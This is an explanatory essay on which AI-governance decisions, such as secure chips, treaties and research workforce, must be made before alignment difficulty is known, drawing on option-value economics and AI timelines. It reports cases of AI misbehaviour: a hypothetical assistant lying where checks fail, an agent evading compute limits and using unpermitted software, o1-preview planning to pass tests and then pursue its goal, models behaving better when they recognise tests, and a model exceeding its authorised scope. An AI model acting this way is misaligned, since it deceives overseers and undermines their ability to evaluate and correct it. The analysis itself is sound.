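# Strategic decisions that must be made before alignment difficulty is known

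## What does it mean to decide before knowing how hard alignment is?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Nobody knows how hard this problem is, but governments and companies face decisions whose right answer depends on its difficulty. Some of these decisions take years to carry out or are very hard to undo.

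The design of AI chips is one such decision. Companies train the most capable AI models on many thousands of specialised processors. A government that wanted to limit or inspect that training, alone or under a treaty, would need to learn where the processors are and what they are doing. Engineers could build this check into the hardware by putting a small secure processor beside the main chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough estimates of how long this would take, based on earlier literature and conversations with experts. Adding such a part to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time they need to spread through the world's stock.

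Chip companies plan on a similar timescale. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, intends to sell a generation called Feynman in the second half of 2028, and the technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported in August 2026 that Nvidia was already speeding up Feynman's development and lining up suppliers. Customers plan early too. eeNews Europe quoted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that data centres need land, power and engineering teams "two to three years out". Anyone who wants a checking function inside a 2028 chip therefore has to ask for it well before 2028, without knowing whether alignment will be hard enough to require such controls.

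The United States Congress has been working on part of this decision, though its aim is to stop chip smuggling. Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require some means of detecting diverted chips on export, two years to assess stronger means, and up to two more years to require those. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), by Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, read a similar committee text the same way and counted about four years in the worst case. Huizenga's text would not direct the department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. That leaves software checks and audits, which can start sooner. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes that software location checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof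 hardware, and that the hardware would probably need significant further research. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

### Why the difficulty is in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make a language model behave as intended. People rate the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI developer Anthropic, another model supplies much of the feedback, based on written principles. Both methods depend on an evaluator who can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is harder when the model is more capable than the evaluator. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this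 to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's.

The 2024 article *How difficult is AI Alignment?* gives a hypothetical example of what could go wrong. An assistant called Helper is penalized in training for false statements, so it gives accurate answers. Then a user asks whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit, which human experts cannot settle. The true answer is yes, but Helper can tell that its overseers would prefer no and that nobody can catch the lie until the policy has taken effect, so it answers no. Training had taught it to give answers that evaluators reward, and those answers were true only as long as the evaluators could check them.

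Optimists doubt that training produces systems like Helper. They suspect that models naturally lean towards simple, honest strategies and will learn them even where a cleverer strategy would earn slightly more reward. Pessimists expect a sufficiently capable model to learn what its overseers are like and tailor its behaviour to them. But both sides predict much the same behaviour from any system that people can still check.

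Early experiments did little to separate the two views. In 2024 an automated research agent tried to get around the limits on its computing time and to download software it had no permission to use. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* treats this as an ordinary failure of a crude objective, because the developers had asked for finished research without penalizing the use of resources, and the agent made no attempt to hide. The same year, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found more worrying behavior in OpenAI's o1-preview. Told to put one goal above all others, the model planned in its reasoning to pick the strategy that would get it through testing and into deployment, where it could pursue the goal again. But the instruction came close to inviting this, and the set-up left out many ordinary safeguards. The test showed that a model can scheme in this way, but it gave little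 evidence of how often a carefully trained one would. Both episodes also involve models much weaker than today's.

Developers' choices also affect how hard alignment is. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* suggests that Constitutional AI might be enough to align a plain language model but fail for an equally capable agent trained through reinforcement learning to pursue a single goal. Any estimate of the difficulty therefore depends partly on a prediction of which systems companies will build.

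### The easy, middle and hard cases

In March 2023, Anthropic divided the possibilities for how hard alignment is into three groups. In its optimistic scenarios, safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe because techniques such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient, and the main worries are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In its intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In its pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and developers must not build or deploy very advanced AI at all. Anthropic said that its role would be to speed up beneficial uses in the first case, to find and spread safe training methods in the second, and in the third to gather evidence that safety methods fail and raise the alarm. It also warned that the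 most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, which is a problem for anyone who would rather wait and see.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the same range into finer levels. It builds on an informal sketch by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be enough to align a transformative AI system, meaning roughly one powerful enough to change the world's strategic situation. Most later techniques build on the earlier ones.

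| Level | What would be enough | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special technique: systems follow the commonsense meaning of their instructions | Easy |
| 2 | Careful use of RLHF | Easy |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Easy |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI tools that help people judge work they could not judge unaided | Middle |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, improved by AI systems that do research on it | Middle |
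| 6 | Oversight that also examines the model's internal workings | Middle |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises | Middle |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments come too late or are too dangerous | Hard |
| 9 | A fundamentally new kind of AI in place of deep learning | Hard |
| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible | Hard |

Past level 3 on the scale, Martin assumes that good behaviour under testing no longer shows that a system has the intended goal. Past level 7, he assumes a "sharp left turn", the researcher Nate Soares's term for a sudden gain in ability that makes earlier alignment techniques useless. In 2023, Martin judged that the methods then used on leading models were between levels 2 and 3.

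The three cases in the table follow the grouping in *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, and they match Anthropic's scenarios fairly well. In the easy case, current methods are largely enough. In the middle case, alignment needs substantial new research, which can succeed. In the hard case, researchers find no adequate solution in the time available.

The cases and the levels match only loosely at the hard end. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, alignment is impossible, which corresponds only to level 10, while levels 8 and 9 leave room for a solution that might take decades. Unlike the levels, the cases depend on how much time is left. A level 6 problem with two years to go could well be the hard case, and a level 8 problem with thirty years to go might be the middle one. People can therefore partly choose which case they end up in, by slowing development or putting more researchers to work.

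The uncertainty matters because the three cases call for different actions. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Martin points out that strategies that are beneficial and even necessary in an easy scenario can be catastrophic in a hard one. RLHF is his recurring example. Improving it makes systems safe if RLHF is sufficient for alignment, but otherwise the same work makes them more capable and easier to sell while hiding the faults that would have warned people.

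Some writers plan mainly for the middle case. Anthropic took a version of this view in 2023, when it described a research programme directed mainly at intermediate scenarios, "where AI safety research is most likely to have an outsized impact", with a duty to sound the alarm in pessimistic ones. Because the reasoning is about where effort changes the outcome, a person can accept it and still think another case is more probable. Others object to spreading effort over all the scenarios in this way.

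### Lead time, lock-in and latest start date

A measure's lead time is the time between deciding on it and having it work. International inspectors could start counting chips in data centres at once if governments let them in, whereas Scher and Thiergart estimate that an inference-only chip, which can run finished models but cannot practically train new ones, would take at least two years to develop and test, with mass production still to follow. Lead times can shrink. Tom's Hardware inferred from Nvidia's published plans that the company had cut the development cycle of its central processors from four years to two, probably by adding a second design team. But some steps have to be done in order, and spending more does not remove them.

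Lock-in is a state in which reversing an earlier choice has become very difficult or impossible. Chips that companies have already sold are an example. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, although it searched only for large sites. Smuggling makes the chips harder to count. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A government can decide next year to register every new chip at the factory, but it will still have to search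 for the old ones, and each year of delay adds more chips to find.

The latest start date for a measure is the date by which people need it, minus its lead time. Suppose a treaty will need secure chips to make up most of the world's stock by the start of 2032. With Scher and Thiergart's lead time of two to five years, work must begin between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030, and a planner who needs to be sure of finishing on time has to start at the earlier date. If good evidence about alignment arrives in 2029, this planner will have had to choose without it. Whether starting early was right then depends on how the harm from wasted effort compares with the harm from finishing late.

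### The choices that cannot all wait

Seven choices have long lead times, a risk of lock-in, or both:

- Developers who settle on a training paradigm, the general way they build a generation of AI systems, fit their tools, data and staff to it, and going back to a design that people can inspect more easily would mean writing off much of that investment.
- Compute governance is the use of control or knowledge of AI chips and data centres to apply rules to AI development, and it relies on hardware that takes years to design and is hard to recall after sale.
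- Governments are unlikely to trust a treaty on AI that they cannot check, and Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of checking methods still needed years of research and development.
- A conditional rule, which lawmakers or companies fix now and which takes effect only if a stated danger appears, is of little use unless the tests, the inspectors and the legal powers exist before the danger does.
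- The alignment research workforce grows only as fast as people can learn the field, so a large budget in an emergency would not quickly produce experienced researchers.
- A company's safety culture forms through years of hiring and habit. Anthropic argued in 2023 that research alone was not enough, and that a developer also needs the institutional knowledge to put new safety findings into real systems quickly.
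- The crunch period is the possibly short time in which AI systems can do most alignment research but have not yet passed beyond human oversight, and a developer that starts preparing only when it begins may still be preparing when it ends.

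## When does it pay to act before the evidence arrives?

Starting a measure before anyone knows how hard alignment is may waste resources on something unnecessary, but waiting may mean learning that the measure is needed when it is too late to build it. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, beginning with whether to develop a piece of wild land.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers an owner who can develop a tract of land now, develop it later, or leave it alone. Development is permanent. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state, but the owner will find out before the later decision.

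Waiting has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose developed land will be worth 5, and natural land will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both uses are worth 5 on average, so a conventional analyst, who compares only the averages, would rate them equally. But an owner who waits can keep the land natural if it proves to be worth 10 and develop it if it proves to be worth 0, which yields 7.5 on average. The option value of waiting is the extra 2.5.

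*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the general formula for option value, E[max(D, N)] − max(E[D], E[N]), where D and N are the future values of developed and natural land and E is the average over possible outcomes. The first term is what the owner gets on average by choosing after the facts are in, and the second is what the owner gets on average by choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because an owner can always ignore better information. This holds whether or not the owner dislikes risk. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in a separate paper in 1974.

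Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to companies. In their simplest example, a firm can build a widget factory but cannot undo the investment. Next year the price of widgets will either rise or fall, and then stay where it is. Building today may look profitable on average, but a firm that gives up a year's income to wait can build only if the price rises, and avoid the loss if it falls. Fisher proved that the factory model and the land model are mathematically equivalent. He explained that in both, delay is worth something only if the decision maker learns during it and is still free to act on what they learn.

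Lead time matters for the second of Fisher's conditions. In the land model, the owner can develop immediately in the second period, but a government that decides in 2029 to put secure chips in every data centre will not have them that year.

The theory also supports opposite conclusions depending on which act a person treats as permanent, so people on both sides of the argument about early precaution can appeal to it. Option value is a reason to hold off on training a very capable AI system if the training is like developing the land, but it is also a reason to hold off on designing a tamper-proof chip if designing the chip is like building the factory.

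### Sunk costs and lasting damage

Environmental policy has the same ambiguity, which economists studied for much of the 1990s. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) separates the two forces. If a rule makes power stations install scrubbers and the pollution turns out to be harmless, nobody gets the money back, which is a reason to wait. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years whatever people later decide, which is a reason to act early. Ignoring the first force biases an ordinary cost-benefit analysis toward the policy, and ignoring the second biases it against.

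In Pindyck's basic model, the sunk cost of acting outweighs the case for acting early, so uncertainty favors waiting. The damage done by each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random, and society can pay a one-off cost to end its emissions for good. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should pay as soon as the expected damage from a unit of emissions matches the cost of eliminating it. Pindyck multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that shrinks as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4%, no upward or downward trend and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so society should wait until the expected damage is twice the cost. But the model assumes that emissions stop on the day society adopts the policy. Applying the result to a measure that takes four years to work ignores that delay, which is the main reason to act early.

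*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) models two kinds of irreversibility together. A society that expects to learn more might emit less today to avoid damage it can't reverse, or spend less on pollution controls to avoid equipment it may not need. According to Pindyck's summary, Kolstad found that faster learning means lower emissions now if the controls involve no sunk cost, but that the effect can go either way once some of the cost is sunk. A companion paper by Kolstad, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. A government can let a temporary tax lapse if the damage proves small, so less of the precaution is irreversible.

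*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines whether a society that expects to learn more about a risk should be more or less careful today. The paper tests the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration on the environment, which states that "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage.

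Suppose two societies use the same possibly toxic product, whose harm grows with total use. One will never learn more about the harm, while the other expects research results. The society that expects results will adjust its use sensibly once it has them. This makes it better off on average, so it can use more of the product now. But its future is also less predictable, because it will react strongly to whatever the research shows, and people who save for uncertain times would therefore use less today.

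Caution is the better choice only if the society's prudence is more than twice its risk aversion. If v is the satisfaction people get from consumption in the later period, risk aversion is −v″/v′, which measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence is −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future leads them to save. For the most common family of utility functions, in which relative risk aversion is constant, the condition holds only if that constant is below 1. Gollier and colleagues note that published estimates of it run from 0.1 to 100.

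In their simulations, the effect of better evidence on early use of the product depended on relative risk aversion. With relative risk aversion at 0.5, moving from worthless evidence to the most informative evidence they tried cut early use from 10 units to 4. When the society also had no way to clean up the poison faster than it decayed naturally, early use fell below 2. With relative risk aversion at 2, better evidence raised early use, and adding the clean-up limit made the effect rise in some places and fall in others.

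Where the condition fails, the result implies only that society should take less precaution today than it would if no evidence were coming. Some precaution can still be right. The model also assumes that people can cut their use as soon as the results arrive. If they need more time to respond than the warning gives them, a society that expects results is no better placed than one that will never have any, because the results come too late to use.

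### Insurance, and the trouble with buying it early

Economists who modelled climate policy often compared early action to insurance. In *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*, Manne and Richels (1992) estimated the cost of limiting carbon dioxide emissions, as a way of thinking about how much to pay for protection against a danger of unknown size. In *The Greenhouse Debate*, Manne and Richels (1995) described the task as finding a hedging strategy that balances the risks of waiting against those of acting too soon. A hedge can be partial, just as a homeowner can buy insurance that covers only some losses.

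In simulations by Manne and Richels, and in others by William Nordhaus, the prospect of learning more had little effect on the best policy, and people used this result to argue for modest emissions cuts. Gollier and colleagues suspect that the result came from the models' assumptions. Many such models used a logarithmic utility function, for which prudence is exactly twice risk aversion, so the two effects cancel. They also put no limit on undoing the damage. The economist Charles Manski was still making the insurance argument in Northwestern University's *Earth Day 2026* (2026), where he complained that both sides of the climate debate claim more certainty than the science supports.

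Precautions are easiest to take early, when people know least about the risks. David Collingridge made this point about technology in general in 1980, and it became known as the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control. His summary, reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, he went on, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. A young technology is easy to change because few people depend on it, but that also means few people have seen what it does. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the harmful effects become visible only as companies deploy the technology and scale it up.

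Collingridge recommended that people stop trying to predict a technology's effects and prefer decisions they can correct later. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in which a technology such as generative AI spreads from sector to sector while society learns how dangerous it is. In the model, adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

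Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, found that in many scenarios, rules that apply after harm occurs, especially legal liability, do better than restrictions imposed in advance. Liability lets people wait for the facts and makes the company that caused the harm pay for it. It works less well for the losses that worry alignment researchers, which could exceed what any company could pay or leave no functioning court to order payment.

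### An illustrative example

None of these models includes a lead time, so the following example adds one, using invented numbers. Alignment has a 10% chance of being hard. A measure that costs 1 prevents a loss of 20 if alignment is hard and achieves nothing otherwise. Evidence of whether alignment is hard arrives in year 3, and if it is hard, the harm comes in year 5. A planner can start the measure now, or wait and start it only if the evidence shows that alignment is hard.

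| Lead time | Quality of the evidence | Value of acting now | Value of waiting for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Always right | 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 | 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 |
| 4 years | Always right | 1 | 0 |
| 2 years | Detects half of hard cases; false alarm in 10% of the others | 1 | 0.95 − 0.09 = 0.86 |

With a lead time of two years, a planner who waits spends the money only in the hard case, where the net gain is 20 − 1 = 19. Waiting beats acting now by an option value of 0.9, which comes from the 90% chance of saving the cost of 1. With a lead time of four years, a measure started in year 3 is ready in year 7, two years after the harm, so waiting is worth nothing. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure new chips would take two to five years, so whether it is better to wait on those chips depends on which end of the range proves accurate.

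The imperfect evidence in the last row detects a hard case with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and each detection is worth 19, which gives 0.95. It raises a false alarm with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and each false alarm wastes 1. Waiting for an alarm is therefore worth 0.86, which is less than acting now. At this false alarm rate, waiting is better only if the evidence detects at least 57% of hard cases.

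But a planner who reaches year 3 without an alarm could start anyway. By then the chance that alignment is hard has fallen only to about 6%, and 6% of a loss of 20 is still more than the cost of 1. This planner will therefore start whatever the evidence shows, and so gets the same value of 1 as a planner who started at once. This agrees with Fisher's proof that option value is never negative. In the example, waiting does not reduce the value as long as the planner starts by the latest start date, which is year 3 for a two-year measure and year 1 for a four-year one. In practice nobody knows either date exactly, so anyone who plans to start at the last moment risks being late.

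Most measures also come in stages. Suppose the four-year measure begins with two years of design work that costs 0.1, followed by two years of construction that costs 0.9. A planner could pay for the design now and build only if the evidence shows that alignment is hard. That plan is worth 0.1 × (20 − 0.9) − 0.1 = 1.81, compared with 1 for paying for everything now and 0 for waiting. Doing the design early shortens the remaining lead time enough to fit within the warning period. Winter and Bullock make a related argument about law in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate transformative AI before they know what rules they will need, and that optimists and pessimists about the technology both have reason to agree. The case for paying for design first is weaker where design makes up most of the cost, or where an unfinished design goes out of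 date with each new generation of chips.

The 10% probability of the hard case is the least certain number in the example. Acting now is better than never acting as long as that probability is above 5%, but informed people's estimates of it differ by much more than 5 percentage points. Some analysts avoid choosing a probability and instead compare the regret of each choice, which is the difference between its result and the best result possible in the case that came true.

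### What the example leaves out

The example assumes one planner, but AI involves several competing companies and governments. Suppose a company takes a precaution, but there is an even chance that a rival without it causes the harm anyway. The value of acting now falls from 1 to 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 0, and the company bears the whole cost. Gollier and Treich (2003) explained why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or where pollution is global, even when they would be efficient. Rivals can also bring the harm forward. If a race moves it from year 5 to year 4, even the two-year measure comes too late for anyone who waits for the evidence.

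In the example, evidence arrives in year 3 whatever anyone does. Fisher and Hanemann call this assumption independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), and point out that Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper also made it. Research on existing systems can provide some evidence about alignment, but some comes only from building more capable systems and seeing how they behave. It may not be clear before then whether we are in one of Anthropic's pessimistic scenarios. If so, the evidence and the danger could arrive together, and any measure that takes time to prepare would have to be started before the evidence arrives. People also learn from starting to build a measure. An early prototype might show that attackers can defeat a chip's tamper-proof enclosure, and it is better to find that out before a treaty depends on the enclosure.

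Precaution can also change when the evidence arrives. The clearest case is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable systems without stopping it. Suppose companies delay the dangerous systems by two years, so that the harm would come in year 7. If the evidence comes from research on existing models, it still arrives in year 3, and a planner can wait for it and have a four-year measure ready just in time. Waiting was worth nothing for such a measure without the delay, and is now worth 1.9, minus any losses from the delay itself. If the evidence comes only from the more capable systems, it is also delayed by two years, to year 5. The warning period is still two years, and a planner who waits is as late as before.

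Other precautions can make the evidence worse. If better RLHF hides warning signs, as Martin feared, developers are less likely to find out that alignment is hard when it is. A company that spends heavily on making its models look well behaved, and plans to take stronger measures if they ever look dangerous, may be hiding the signs it is waiting for.

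## How much time is there, and when could the evidence come?

Many measures are needed before AI systems take over AI research, because capabilities could then improve faster than people can design chips, negotiate treaties or train researchers. Forecasts of when AI will take over this research differ by more than twenty years. Whether decisions can wait also depends on how far ahead of that point clear evidence about alignment difficulty arrives, and it may not arrive before then.

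### When AI might automate AI research

OpenAI restated its target date for an automated AI researcher in *Research acceleration* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the *AI 2027* scenario, uses its own milestones, one for coding and one for research. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

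| Milestone | What would count | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher | A system that advances AI research under human supervision and sets its own research questions | March 2028 | A company's target, so no probability attached |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 (two forecasters' medians, April 2026) | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible (condition spelled out in August) |
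| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AGI | A commercial system beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters (medians, spring 2026) | AGI arrives before 2100 |

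OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's goal as an automated researcher that would set its own research questions, which is close to the work that agents now do least.

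In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August 2026 the group added a simple model based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027.

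On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) set out METR's caveats: the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the gain, and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this.

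Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in his AI newsletter, he put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and complained that people were reacting late to things the companies had been saying for months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that even most people who fear AI takeover expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

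The much later dates in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) come partly from a broader question, since a system could automate AI research long before it outperforms professionals in every office job. The median expert also gave AGI only an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, but the date by which AGI has even odds of arriving is closer to the late 2050s. Wording alone can move such dates by decades. In a survey described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI researchers gave a median of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

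The panel's short-term forecasts have also underestimated progress. Its median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure for a model from Anthropic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. What the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. If OpenAI's target slips by the same proportion, counting from September 2026, it would be met between March 2028 and early 2031.

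For AI research in particular, the early dates therefore deserve more weight than the panel's. But the newest of them rests heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic, that outsiders cannot check because the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show rivals how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

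### Why evidence about alignment may come late

Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that in one experimental training run, the share of tests in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found that recognising a test made models less likely to break rules covertly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. Researchers will measure a misbehavior rate of 9.8% if it recognises 2% of tests, 7.9% if it recognises 20.6%, and 1% if it recognises 90%. The model looks safer as it recognises more tests, although its behavior with real users has not changed. Researchers could count only the tests where the model wrote out its suspicions, so the true share of recognised tests may have been higher.

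Good behavior in a weak model is also limited evidence of how a strong one will behave, as the Helper example illustrated. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some problems might appear only once AI systems can understand their situation and successfully deceive people. It added that signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot", so developers should assume they could be in one until they have sufficient evidence otherwise.

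The hard case can look like the middle case for a long time. In both, researchers find faults, fix many of them and publish steady progress, but they can't tell from the number of solved problems whether they can solve the rest in time. Because the cases depend on how much time is left, Lifland's change of forecast in November also changed the implied probability of the hard case.

Evidence can also exist for months before the people who need it see it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for the automation of research. METR published that view almost four months later. A company's private evidence about alignment could be just as slow to reach a government.

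### A low risk rating and a shelved model

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the catastrophic risk from its July models as low, and METR agreed after seeing the private version. This is good evidence that those models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that alignment is easy, since a model's risk can be low either because it has the intended goals or because it lacks the ability to do great harm. Ratings also go out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, estimated that AI was speeding up progress by at least 1.5 times. METR's estimate six weeks later was about 2.

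Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A leading developer's training methods still failed to meet a basic requirement in 2026, which counts against the most optimistic version of the easy case. But the tests caught the failure and the company acted on it, as one would expect if the problem is solvable with effort. It is unclear from the reports whether the model was pursuing a goal of its own or had learned to finish tasks without enough regard for limits, like the research agent that tried to get around its computing limits in 2024.

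OpenAI released a successor, Astra 6.2, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). If OpenAI removed the fault through better training, that favors the easy or middle case. But the newer model's scores could have improved just as much if it only became better at recognising tests. Telling these explanations apart would take tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or a way to examine its internal workings.

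### Could targeted research settle the question cheaply?

Some people think we don't know how hard alignment is mostly because few researchers have studied the question. Most alignment research tries to make models safer, though finding out how hard the problem is might be far easier. The causes of the feared failures, such as training that does not carry over to new situations or a model learning to hide its aims, might already appear in small, harmless systems. Researchers could ask each side of the debate to predict what will happen in such systems, then run the experiment. For example, they could train a model on feedback from weak evaluators alone, using questions that stronger experts can answer, and then have the experts check whether it has become honest or merely convincing.

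The earlier example, with its invented numbers, illustrates what this research might be worth. For the four-year measure, acting at once was worth 1 and waiting was worth nothing. If research brought equally reliable evidence forward from year 3 to year 1, waiting would be worth 1.9. The research would therefore be worth up to 0.9, almost as much as the measure costs.

The main weakness of this research is that its results are lopsided. An experiment that produces deception in a small model, despite the best current training, shows that the failure is real and might persuade doubtful governments. An experiment that finds no deception shows much less, since the failure may need a more capable model. Progress on easier problems, such as making a chatbot polite, may not be informative about the harder ones either. The disagreement is therefore about whether the causes of a hard case exist in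 systems that people can still check. If they do, a modest research budget could settle a great deal within a year or two, but if they appear only near or above human ability, it could not, however well spent. Nobody knows which is true, so the research is worth funding, but a plan that depends on its success is risky.

### From forecasts to a latest start date

Which measures can wait for evidence about alignment depends on how long before the automation of AI research that evidence arrives. Suppose research gives a clear answer about alignment at the end of 2027 and AI research becomes automated at the end of 2029. A measure that takes two years could wait for the answer, but one that takes five could not. If the evidence comes only from systems that are nearly able to automate research, there is almost no time to act on it.

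The table below assumes that a measure must work by the time AI automates AI research. For the expert panel, it uses AGI dates instead, which probably makes the last two rows too late.

| Needed by | Source of the date | Latest start, 1-year lead time | 3-year lead time | 5-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2026 | End of 2024 | End of 2022 |
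| March 2028 | OpenAI's target | March 2027 | March 2025 | March 2023 |
| 2039 | Expert panel, date with a 25% chance if AGI comes before 2100 | 2038 | 2036 | 2034 |
| 2050 | Expert panel, median | 2049 | 2047 | 2045 |

If either of the two early dates is right, it is already too late to start work on secure new chips and have them ready in time, even at the short end of Scher and Thiergart's estimate. If the panel's median is right, even a five-year project could wait until 2045. But a careful planner would not use the median, because a measure timed for it would arrive too late half the time.

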